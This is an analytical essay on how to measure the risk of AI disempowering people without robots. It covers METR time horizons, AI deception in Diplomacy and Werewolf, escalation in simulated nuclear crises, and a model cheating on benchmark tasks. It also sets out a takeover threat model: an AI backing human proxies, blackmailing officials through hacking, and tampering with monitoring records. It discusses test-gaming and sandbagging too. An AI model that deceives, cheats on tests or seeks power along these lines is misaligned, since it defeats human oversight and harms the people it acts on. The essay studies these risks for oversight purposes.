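AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person about a working week, and the length of task that the best models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026). The measurements come from METR, Cotra's employer, where Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* in November 2026.

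METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays experienced programmers and security specialists to do each task as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then makes six separate attempts at the same task. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time people needed. The *50 percent time horizon* is the task length at which that chance is one half. The curve has this form:

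P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 percent horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates h and b separately for each model. With a horizon of 40 hours and b set to 1 for illustration, the chances would be:

| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 99% |
| 10 hours | 80% |
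| 40 hours | 50% |
| 160 hours | 20% |

The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. Models usually finish several times faster than people. The 50 percent success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

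A week is well above what Cotra expected. In January 2026 she guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave only about a one in five chance that it would pass 40 hours. Two months later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours.

The exact number is uncertain, though. The margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. METR has since added longer ones, but most of the human times in the new set are estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed the earlier data and found that a consistent error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would turn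 40 hours into anything from 17 to 92. The doubling time hardly changed, so it is much more certain that AI is improving fast than what level it has reached.

Cheating can also make a model's time horizon hard to measure. GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules on some of METR's tasks. METR estimated its horizon at about 11 hours when it counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. A willingness to cheat would be useful in a power struggle, but METR's reviewers detected this model's cheating.

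### What a week of programming implies for politics

The tasks behind METR's chart are nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The chart doesn't measure how likely an AI takeover is, as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) notes, although people on both sides of the argument have used it as if it did.

A 50 percent success rate is useful to a programmer, who can throw away a failed attempt and start again. METR's six attempts work this way, since nothing carries over from one to the next. An AI that tried to bribe an official and failed could not start over with the same official, who would remember the attempt and might call the police.

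The contractors METR hires are also new to the task. A task that takes them 40 hours may take much less time for an employee who already knows the software. Politics depends even more on background knowledge, such as who owes whom a favour.

Models have done worse on messier tasks from the start. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that in METR's original 2025 results, no model succeeded more than 30 percent of the time on the messier half of the tasks. Models have improved enormously since then, but they still do worse on messier tasks. METR recently asked models to design new tests of AI for its researchers to use, and its staff did not consider any of the tests useful. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, and METR rated its work "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model's work had been clearly below the bar.

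*Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's study of its own staff's use of AI, found a similar gap. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI's agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They did well at checking on training runs but failed at three-quarters of the complex coding tasks involving the systems for running models. If agents complete slightly under half of tasks that take about three hours, their 50 percent horizon on that work is less than a tenth of a week.

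Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is even wider at 80 percent reliability. By his figures, AI can complete tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google at that rate, whereas extrapolations from METR's chart imply horizons 33 and 41 times as long. However, some of the tasks employees hand over may be impossible. If a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect model would succeed only 80 percent of the time, so part of Naam's gap could come from the tasks rather than the models. The 46 percent figure is less sensitive to this problem.

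A large gap in ability need not mean a long wait. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields it examined, from different starting levels. If AI's horizon in politics were 1,000 times shorter than in software but doubled just as quickly, politics would be about 10 doublings behind:

10 × 3.6 months = 36 months

Three years is not very reassuring, but nobody has measured AI's time horizon on political tasks or how fast it doubles. Naam finds that AI's ability on OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. METR's Matt Putz expects trends to remain difficult to establish for work that is hard to check.

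### Games and simulated crises

Multiplayer games provide more direct evidence, because opponents lie and change their plans. In the classic example, the board game Diplomacy, seven players each run a European power before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then all reveal their moves at once. Players need allies to win, but the rules don't require allies to keep their promises.

In 2022 Meta's Cicero, a system built specially to play Diplomacy, played 40 online games against 82 people who didn't know it was a machine. It scored 25.8 percent on average, more than double its opponents' 12.4 percent, and ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than once. *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, a 2024 study of about two dozen further games, found that Cicero won mainly by moving its armies well and that people were still better at deceiving and persuading.

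General-purpose models can now play Diplomacy without special training. In 2025 Alex Duffy of the media company Every ran about 15 games among 18 models, seven at a time. OpenAI's o3 won most often, largely by deceiving the others. In one game Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to winning with Claude Opus 4 as its ally. Then o3 persuaded Opus to change sides by promising a four-way draw, which the contest's rules didn't allow. Soon afterwards o3 eliminated Opus. A human player who knew the rules would have seen through the lie. The contest had few games and only AI players, so it can't show how o3 would have done against experienced people.

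GPT-5 was more dominant at Werewolf, a party game in which two secret werewolves try to avoid being voted out by four villagers. In 2025 the French company Foaster paired seven models against each other for 210 games, and GPT-5 won 58 of its 60. Its opponents were again other models, several of them much weaker. Each game also ends after a few rounds, so a lie has to last for minutes rather than years.

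Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested something closer to statecraft in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led nuclear-armed states against one another in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Claude won about two-thirds of its games against the other two. It built trust by keeping its word while the stakes were low, then escalated further than it had announced once they rose.

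These models reasoned about what their opponents believed, which is a large part of strategy. They were also reckless. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games, and no model surrendered, however badly it was losing. GPT-5.2 held back in games without a time limit and lost them, but in games with a deadline it escalated sharply as the deadline approached and won most of them. Testing it in only one of those formats would have made it look either very weak or very strong.

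In late 2025 the company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies for about two weeks in real markets, where their opponents included people. Qwen3 Max made about 22 percent, but four of the six lost money, and GPT-5 lost more than 60 percent. Results over two weeks of trading are mostly luck, and other traders had no reason to notice such small accounts, let alone plan against them. GPT-5.6 Sol did have rivals to outwit in the vending machine test where models agreed on prices, and it charged less than the prices it had agreed to.

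All the models in these contests are older than the best ones available now, which may well play better. But even with better players, the games would leave out much of what makes a real struggle for power difficult. They end within hours or weeks. The players can't change the rules partway through, as a parliament can, and no court, newspaper or foreign government steps in when one side gets too strong. Losing does the players no harm, so they have no reason to fear a gamble. And no opponent can find out that a player is an AI with its own plans and have it switched off. Cicero's opponents might have united against it if they had known it was an AI.

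### An efficient market for power

People in a real struggle can do all of these things, and *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* reports an argument against takeover based on this. The writer's friend holds that there is mostly "an efficient market for power". In an efficient financial market, traders can't find easy profits because others have already taken them. Similarly, ambitious people have looked for ways to gain power for thousands of years, and their rivals have learned to block the obvious ones. People also adapt when somebody finds a new way or something happens that nobody can explain, so a society resists takeover, whereas a hacker can suddenly gain control of a computer that was running normally.

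People can respond to an attempt to take power while it is happening. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea, and members of parliament got past soldiers and voted to cancel it within about three hours. Societies also learn between attempts. After Franklin Roosevelt won four presidential elections, Americans changed their constitution so that no one could be elected president more than twice.

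The writer replies that some people have seized countries anyway, and that an AI could back several candidates as proxies and keep trying after failures until a crisis gave one of them an opening. That might not take long, because AI could cause the crisis by creating mass unemployment. The writer concedes that most people with such ambitions fail, but does not accept that the winners were merely lucky. The writer's reason is that very few people scheme to rule a country, but a large share of dictators did, and Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years in advance.

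Hitler's career supports the point about repeated failure. He was imprisoned after his attempted coup in 1923. The authorities responded to the threat by banning his party, and several German states later banned him from speaking in public, but they relaxed and lifted all these bans within a few years. He became chancellor ten years after the coup.

But Hitler and Lenin are famous because they succeeded. The same goes for Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred Spaniards and a great many local allies. Counting only such cases makes seizing power look much easier than it is. It also makes ambition look more effective. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the world has 5 billion adults and 50 dictators, that one adult in 10,000 is a determined schemer, and that half the dictators come from this group. There would be 500,000 schemers and 25 of them would be dictators,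 so a schemer's chance would be:

25 ÷ 500,000 = 1 in 20,000

For everyone else, the chance of becoming a dictator would be about 1 in 200 million. Scheming would make a person 10,000 times more likely to become one and would still almost always fail. An AI that backed a hundred schemers chosen at random would have about a 0.5 percent chance of getting a dictator. The earlier illustration, in which a hundred proxies gave a 63 percent chance of success, assumed that each had a 1 percent chance. To reach 1 percent, the AI's help would have to make each schemer 200 times more likely to succeed.

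It could do much better by choosing people who were already close to power. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which about half (227) succeeded. Their count leaves out plots that the police broke up or the plotters abandoned, so the success rate for people who start planning a coup is lower. Even so, an ambitious general is far more likely to succeed than an ambitious clerk, though a nervous government also watches its generals most closely.

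### What repeated failure costs

Repeated attempts help an AI less if each failure makes the next attempt harder. Suppose an AI makes a hundred attempts in sequence, and the first has a 1 percent chance of success. If nobody learns from the failures, the chance of at least one success is 63 percent. If each failure makes people warier and cuts the next attempt's chance by a tenth, the chance of at least one success is just under 10 percent, and further attempts would add almost nothing. If each failure cuts the next attempt's chance by only a hundredth, it is 47 percent.

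Which of these is closer to the truth depends on whether outsiders can tell that an AI was behind a failed attempt. If an AI helped a candidate who then lost an election, the loss would look ordinary and nobody would learn of the AI's help. People would learn a lot from a failed coup or a proxy who confessed. The AI would also learn from its failures and might improve its later attempts, although its feedback would be as slow and confusing as any other political plotter's.

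Backing all hundred proxies at once would give people less time to adapt, but one discovery could then expose the whole plan. If each proxy independently had a 1 percent chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one did would be 63 percent. The AI could reduce this risk by using proxies who didn't know about one another or didn't know they were helping an AI.

The strength of the market comparison depends on who else has good AI. Financial markets are hard to beat because many traders have similar information and computers, but somebody with much better information can still make a fortune. If governments, newspapers and rival politicians all had AI as capable as the plotter's, they could search for suspicious patterns and respond quickly. One commenter on the post expects that if AI made everybody more persuasive, more people would compete for power and power would end up more evenly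 spread. Another describes the opposite outcome, in which the small group that owns the machinery uses it to concentrate power. Competition of this kind is a much better defence against an AI that is slightly ahead of everyone else than against one that is far ahead.

An AI might also succeed without being a good strategist if the people it recruits can do the planning. A third commenter imagines a likeable but not especially clever AI that brings together talented people who are unhappy with how things are. Five people with different skills could form an effective team if they all trusted the same AI, even if they would never have trusted one another. The commenter admits that the people who seem most attached to chatbots are mostly not the engineers and security experts such an AI would need.

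### Many copies of one AI

Most of these contests had one copy of a model playing each part, whereas Karnofsky's scenario has hundreds of millions of copies working together. Some of the work of a power struggle is easy to divide. For example, a thousand copies could each take one official, read everything that official had published and plan how to approach them. No human conspiracy has had a thousand skilled members who shared exactly the same goal and never lost interest in the work.

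Other parts of a plan can't be divided among many copies of an AI. METR counts solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than a thousand-hour task, because each problem can go to a different person. A long task in METR's sense is one where each step depends on what happened in the last. Winning a president's trust is a task of this kind, and so is waiting to see how a rival reacts. A plan may also have to wait for an event with a fixed date, such as an election, and running more copies doesn't shorten that wait.

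Copies would help with judgement only if they made different mistakes. If each of 101 advisers had a 60 percent chance of judging a politician correctly, and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 98 percent of the time. If they all made the same errors, the majority would be right 60 percent of the time, the same as one adviser. Copies of one model would fall between these two cases, probably closer to the second when their mistakes came from the training they shared. So if one copy chose an unreliable general as a proxy, others might make the same kind of choice in other countries.

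The Werewolf contest offers very limited evidence on whether copies of a model can coordinate. One model played both werewolves, so its two copies had to deceive the village together, and GPT-5 did this almost perfectly. But two copies that share a secret for a few rounds have little to coordinate. Thousands of copies working for years would have to exchange plans, correct one another and agree on what to do when something went wrong, and they would leave records of this on other people's computers.

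## Which measurements would tell us most

How reassuring slow robotics should be depends on how much of the risk involves robots. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI has a 10 percent chance of disempowering people by a physical route, which needs robots, and a 5 percent chance of doing so by a non-physical route. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (0.90 × 0.95) = 14.5 percent

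If slow robotics cuts the physical risk to 1 percent, the total becomes:

1 − (0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 6 percent

That removes more than half of the risk. If the physical route instead has a 5 percent chance and the non-physical route 10 percent, the total is still 14.5 percent, but the same tenfold cut in the physical risk leaves about 10.5 percent. Someone who knows only that robotics is progressing slowly can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

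The routes are probably linked, because any deliberate takeover requires an AI that wants power. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that such an AI exists, and that it would then have a 50 percent chance of succeeding with robots and a 25 percent chance of succeeding without them. Each route has the same overall chance as at first, 10 and 5 percent, but the total is lower because the successes overlap:

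0.20 × (1 − 0.50 × 0.75) = 12.5 percent

Slow progress in robotics would again cut this risk to about 6 percent. But halving the chance that AI seeks power would halve the total risk regardless of how capable robots were.

Slow robotics could also raise or lower the non-physical risk. An AI that couldn't get robots might put more effort into persuasion. If that raised the non-physical risk from 5 to 8 percent, the total in the first example would fall only to about 9 percent. But slow robotics would also keep many people in paid work, which would slow gradual disempowerment and so might reduce the non-physical risk.

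### What developers and regulators track now

Many current tests of dangerous AI resemble the list of nine capabilities in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023): cyberattacks, deception, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-term planning, developing AI, awareness of its own situation, and spreading copies of itself (self-proliferation).

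The list fits the non-physical route well, because an AI could use most of these abilities without a robot. The authors pointed out that hired people could supply some of the abilities a model lacked. The list included earning money only as part of self-proliferation, as a way to pay for computers.

Shevlane and colleagues also distinguished what a model can do from what it tends to do, which they called its propensity. They left out "structural risks", which depend especially heavily on how AI interacts with society, because testing a model reveals less about them. Gradual disempowerment is largely a risk of this kind, so a developer could run all nine kinds of test and learn little about it.

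PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, and the Existential Risk Observatory track these capabilities on a website they launched around the start of 2026. TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks* page matches them to existing tests. In April 2026 it had these results for the ones most relevant to takeover without robots:

| Capability | Test | Best score | Model | Months without an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
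| Persuasion | MakeMeSay | 60% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 |
| Political strategy | ForecastBench | 23% | GPT-5 | 7 |
| Long-term planning | METR's time horizon | 12% | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 |
| Cyberattacks | CyBench | 55% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 |
| Self-proliferation | RepliBench | 68% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 |

By then, developers had released much stronger models than Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the site had no scores for those stronger models on these tests. It also had no test for deception.

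Some of the tests are also poor measures of the relevant capability. MakeMeSay is a game in which a model tries to get an unsuspecting partner to say a particular word, which is very different from persuading a minister to approve a contract. ForecastBench tests prediction, and GPT-5 got its score with the help of a crowd's forecasts. The planning score counts a 40-hour time horizon as 100 percent, so 12 percent is about five hours. The best models have since reached about 40 hours, which would give them a score near 100 percent, but mostly on software tasks.

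Developers also set capability thresholds, the levels of measured ability at which they require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* tracked persuasion and autonomy alongside cyberattacks and weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) cut the tracked areas to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explained that the company would handle persuasion in other ways, such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying. OpenAI made long-range autonomy and self-replication "research categories", for which it was still developing tests.

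Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects to both changes, arguing that autonomy was improving too fast to leave untracked and that developers shouldn't defend only against dangers they can describe in detail. The objection is strongest for persuasion, because rules about campaigning restrict customers and would do less to stop a model that was persuading people for its own reasons.

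Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a threshold for harmful manipulation, which Google calls exploratory. A model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough to make severe harm more likely. Google recommends only moderate security for such a model, because it expects the harm to develop fairly slowly and thinks society could defend itself.

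This threshold covers misuse by people. Google has a separate level for models that might act against their developers. A model reaches that level when its situational awareness and ability to evade basic oversight are strong enough that Google can't rule out the model "significantly undermining human control". Google then reassesses the risk periodically.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for persuasion, but one of its thresholds depends on how people use AI as well as on what AI can do. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly make a later catastrophe much more likely through sabotage. Anthropic expects this threshold to matter first inside AI companies and perhaps later in governments. An AI that recommended a president's appointments would fit the description well. Another threshold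 covers AI that automates research in fields such as energy, weapons and robotics, although Anthropic currently tests only for the automation of AI research. Anthropic assesses manipulation and cyberattacks under a separate framework that it wrote to comply with the law.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) to always assess four risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code's definition of manipulation includes targeting "high-stakes decision-makers" as well as large populations, so it would apply to an AI trying to win over a president or the voters. Each company sets its own thresholds. Under the code, companies should also consider how many people use a model, how closely people oversee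 it, and whether they could reverse the harm.

Chinese researchers track persuasion too. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. Most of the 18 models tested crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and none crossed a red line in any area. The lab's update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), still covers persuasion, along with deception and self-replication.

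None of these frameworks has a threshold for how much money an AI can earn or control. The closest test is RepliBench, in which models try to pass the identity checks for financial services and buy computing power. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best success rate on 11 RepliBench tasks rose from under 5 percent in early 2023 to over 60 percent by summer 2025. Models were better at getting money and computing power than at copying themselves onto other computers and staying there. The tasks are simplified, and the institute warns that models might not succeed at the real-world versions.

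### Comparing the candidates

A measurement is most useful if it tests an ability that is a bottleneck for some way AI could disempower people without robots, if its results predict what AI does outside the laboratory, and if scores can still rise as AI improves, since a test that every model already passes can't warn us of further progress.

| What to measure | Limits a route without robots? | Do current tests predict real behaviour? | Can scores still rise? |
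|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Yes, if the takeover is deliberate | Poorly | Little room left in contests with experts, plenty in everyday use |
| Economic agency | Partly, since people may give AI a budget | Fairly well | Yes |
| Strategic planning | Yes, if the takeover is deliberate | Poorly | Little room left in software tests, plenty in tests with opponents |
| Cyberattack skill | Partly | Fairly well | Yes, but the top threshold can no longer give warning |
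| Willingness to seek power | Yes, if the takeover is deliberate | Unclear, because AI may recognise a test | Yes |

Survey experiments measure persuasion precisely, but Velez and colleagues found that one open conversation moved people about ten times as far as eight weeks of covert attempts. We would therefore learn little from another contest against debaters. The design in Google DeepMind (2026) is more useful because it measures both how well AI manipulates people and how often it tries. Some participants talk to an AI that the researchers have explicitly steered, and others talk to one that they haven't.

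Studying people who already rely on an AI would be better still. Researchers could give an assistant for six months to managers who consent to some hidden tests, and have it favour one option in harmless decisions such as choosing a caterer. If the managers followed the biased advice more often in the sixth month than in the first, an AI adviser's influence probably grows with familiarity.

Tests of *economic agency* are already more realistic, because Andon Labs' businesses have real customers and pay rent. They could also show a lot of improvement, since most of these businesses still lose money. But profit over three days is mostly noise, so a better measure would be how many months an AI-run business can pay for its wages, rent and computing power without anyone rescuing it.

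*Strategic planning* should be tested against people who know the AI may be plotting something. A company could tell its managers that an AI might be working towards a hidden goal, such as getting a particular supplier chosen, and reward anyone who exposed it. The AI would have several months, and the managers could compare notes, change the rules or cut off its access. Researchers would have to repeat the test in many companies, since one success might be luck. This would be slow and expensive, which is probably why people test AI on the board game Diplomacy instead.

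### Cyberattack skill

Breaking into a computer needs no robots and usually no force, so it belongs to the non-physical route.

Skill at hacking could also make up for weaknesses in other abilities. An AI that couldn't run a shop at a profit might steal money instead. If it couldn't guess what a minister had promised to rivals, it could read the minister's email, and might find material for blackmail there. It could also tamper with the records that its developers use to monitor it.

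But hacking doesn't give an AI authority. If it controlled every computer in a police headquarters, it could send officers false orders, but they would stop obeying once they realised where the orders came from. They could then go back to telephones and paper, at least for a while. An AI would get more from hacking if it also had officials willing to act on what it stole.

Hacking tests predict real behaviour fairly well because they can use the same software that companies use, although a simulated network with nobody defending it is easier to attack than a real one. The UK AI Security Institute found that by late 2025 the best models could complete half of the tasks suited to an apprentice, up from just over 10 percent in early 2024. In 2025 it also tested the first model that could complete a task requiring an expert.

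Less than a year later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI later gave Astra that rating. The company paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, partly because of this evidence and partly because of an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. It also expanded its monitoring, which it estimates takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

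A threshold can change what a developer does, at least for a few weeks. But once a model has crossed the highest threshold, there is none left to provide a warning about the next model. It would now be more useful to measure whether defenders are keeping up, for example by recording how long organisations take to repair the flaws that AI finds.

### Willingness to seek power

A good measure of willingness would apply to every kind of deliberate takeover, as the halving in the earlier calculation illustrates. But a good result would be hard to trust, because a model that recognises a test could behave well just to pass it, as Shevlane and colleagues warned. Anthropic won't guarantee that it can always show its systems are safe from sabotage, partly because AI may get better at detecting and manipulating tests. The UK AI Security Institute found in 2025 that models could deliberately underperform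 when told to, but it had not detected any doing so without being told.

Rare behaviour is also hard to rule out. A model that behaved well in 10,000 honest tests might still misbehave about once in every 3,300 similar situations, which could mean many times a day for a popular model. One clear case of a model secretly trying to gain power should raise the estimated risk more than thousands of clean tests lower it.

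Monitoring real work avoids part of the problem, because an AI that behaves well only in tests risks being caught unless it can tell tests from real tasks. An AI that was unsure might behave well all the time, but we could rely on that only while it stayed unsure.

### Measuring how much power people have handed over

Tests of a model can't show how much power people have given it. Cotra's count of the people AI depends on would help measure one part of this, particularly if it separated specialists from workers whom novices could replace. It would also help to know which decisions people delegate to AI and whether they could take them back.

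Surveys often ask companies whether they use AI, which puts a company that checks its spelling with AI in the same group as one that lets AI choose its suppliers. A better survey would list particular decisions, such as whom to hire, whom to lend to or which benefit claims to reject. For each, it would ask whether AI makes a suggestion, decides unless somebody objects, or decides alone. The UK AI Security Institute reports that people increasingly entrust AI agents with important actions such as transferring assets, but this finding doesn't show how often anyone checks what the agents do.

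A ministry could test whether its officials still make the decisions by slipping harmless but clearly wrong recommendations in among the AI's real ones and counting how many the officials catch. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way. Screeners hardly ever see a real weapon, so their X-ray machines sometimes add the image of a fake one and record whether the screener notices. If officials caught 90 out of 100 wrong recommendations, they would still be making the decisions, but if they caught only ten, they would mostly be signing what the AI wrote. Counting how often officials overrule the AI wouldn't settle the question, because if they accept 99 percent of its recommendations, the AI may nearly always be right or the officials may have stopped reading.

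An organisation could test whether people were able to take over decisions from its AI by switching the AI off for a week. Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims a week and each employee can decide 20. It would need 500 employees to manage without AI. If it had kept only 200, the backlog would grow by 6,000 claims a week until it had hired and trained 300 more. Repeating the test every year would show whether the office was losing the ability to work without AI.

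An AI can't cheat while it is switched off, although it could leave the records in a mess beforehand. The exercise would miss other obstacles to switching an AI off permanently. A bank might manage for a week without its AI but never give it up, because rivals would take its customers. The bank would also have to estimate that loss. Somebody would also need the authority to give the order, and in a government that an AI controlled, the people with that authority might be its proxies.

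### An order of priority

For deliberate takeover, the first thing to measure should be how well AI plans strategically against alert opponents. Every version of such a takeover depends on this ability, and existing tests barely measure it. If AI repeatedly failed to outmanoeuvre ordinary managers who were on guard against it, a takeover through a portfolio of human proxies would seem far-fetched. If it usually succeeded, we would lose one of the best reasons for calm. Until somebody runs such tests, the best substitute is the records of AI-run businesses, which face cheating suppliers, complaining customers and early mistakes that cause trouble later.

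Willingness to seek power should come second. It would come first if the tests for it were trustworthy, because an AI unwilling to seek power would not attempt a takeover. Delegation of authority to AI should come third, because an AI that already controls a budget or advises on appointments needs less money and persuasive skill to gain power. Persuasion should come fourth, tested on people who already rely on an AI. Developers should keep measuring cyberattack skill, but another high score would change estimates of the risk less than evidence about whether defenders are keeping up.

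For gradual disempowerment, the order of importance is almost the reverse. It can happen without any AI wanting power or deceiving anyone, so tests of willingness, hacking and secret planning reveal very little. The most important measurement is whether people could take decisions back, because people who can still change course haven't lost their ability to shape the future. Measuring how much people delegate to AI comes next, because it shows which decisions to check.

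The share of income and tax revenue that comes from human work would show how much companies and governments still need people. Progress in robotics is also worth measuring, since many of the remaining wages would come from physical jobs. Tests of whether AI can do ordinary office work would give the earliest warning, but they don't show how much of that work employers have handed over to it.

If a government could pay for only one new measurement, it should find out which important decisions AI makes and whether people could go back to making them. The answer is relevant to both kinds of disempowerment, and getting it doesn't depend on a model behaving honestly in a test. AI developers can't measure this alone because they can't see whether a ministry's officials read what the AI drafts, but governments can ask the officials. The US Census Bureau has surveyed businesses about their use of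 AI since 2023, and it could add a question about whether their staff would still know how to do the work without AI.
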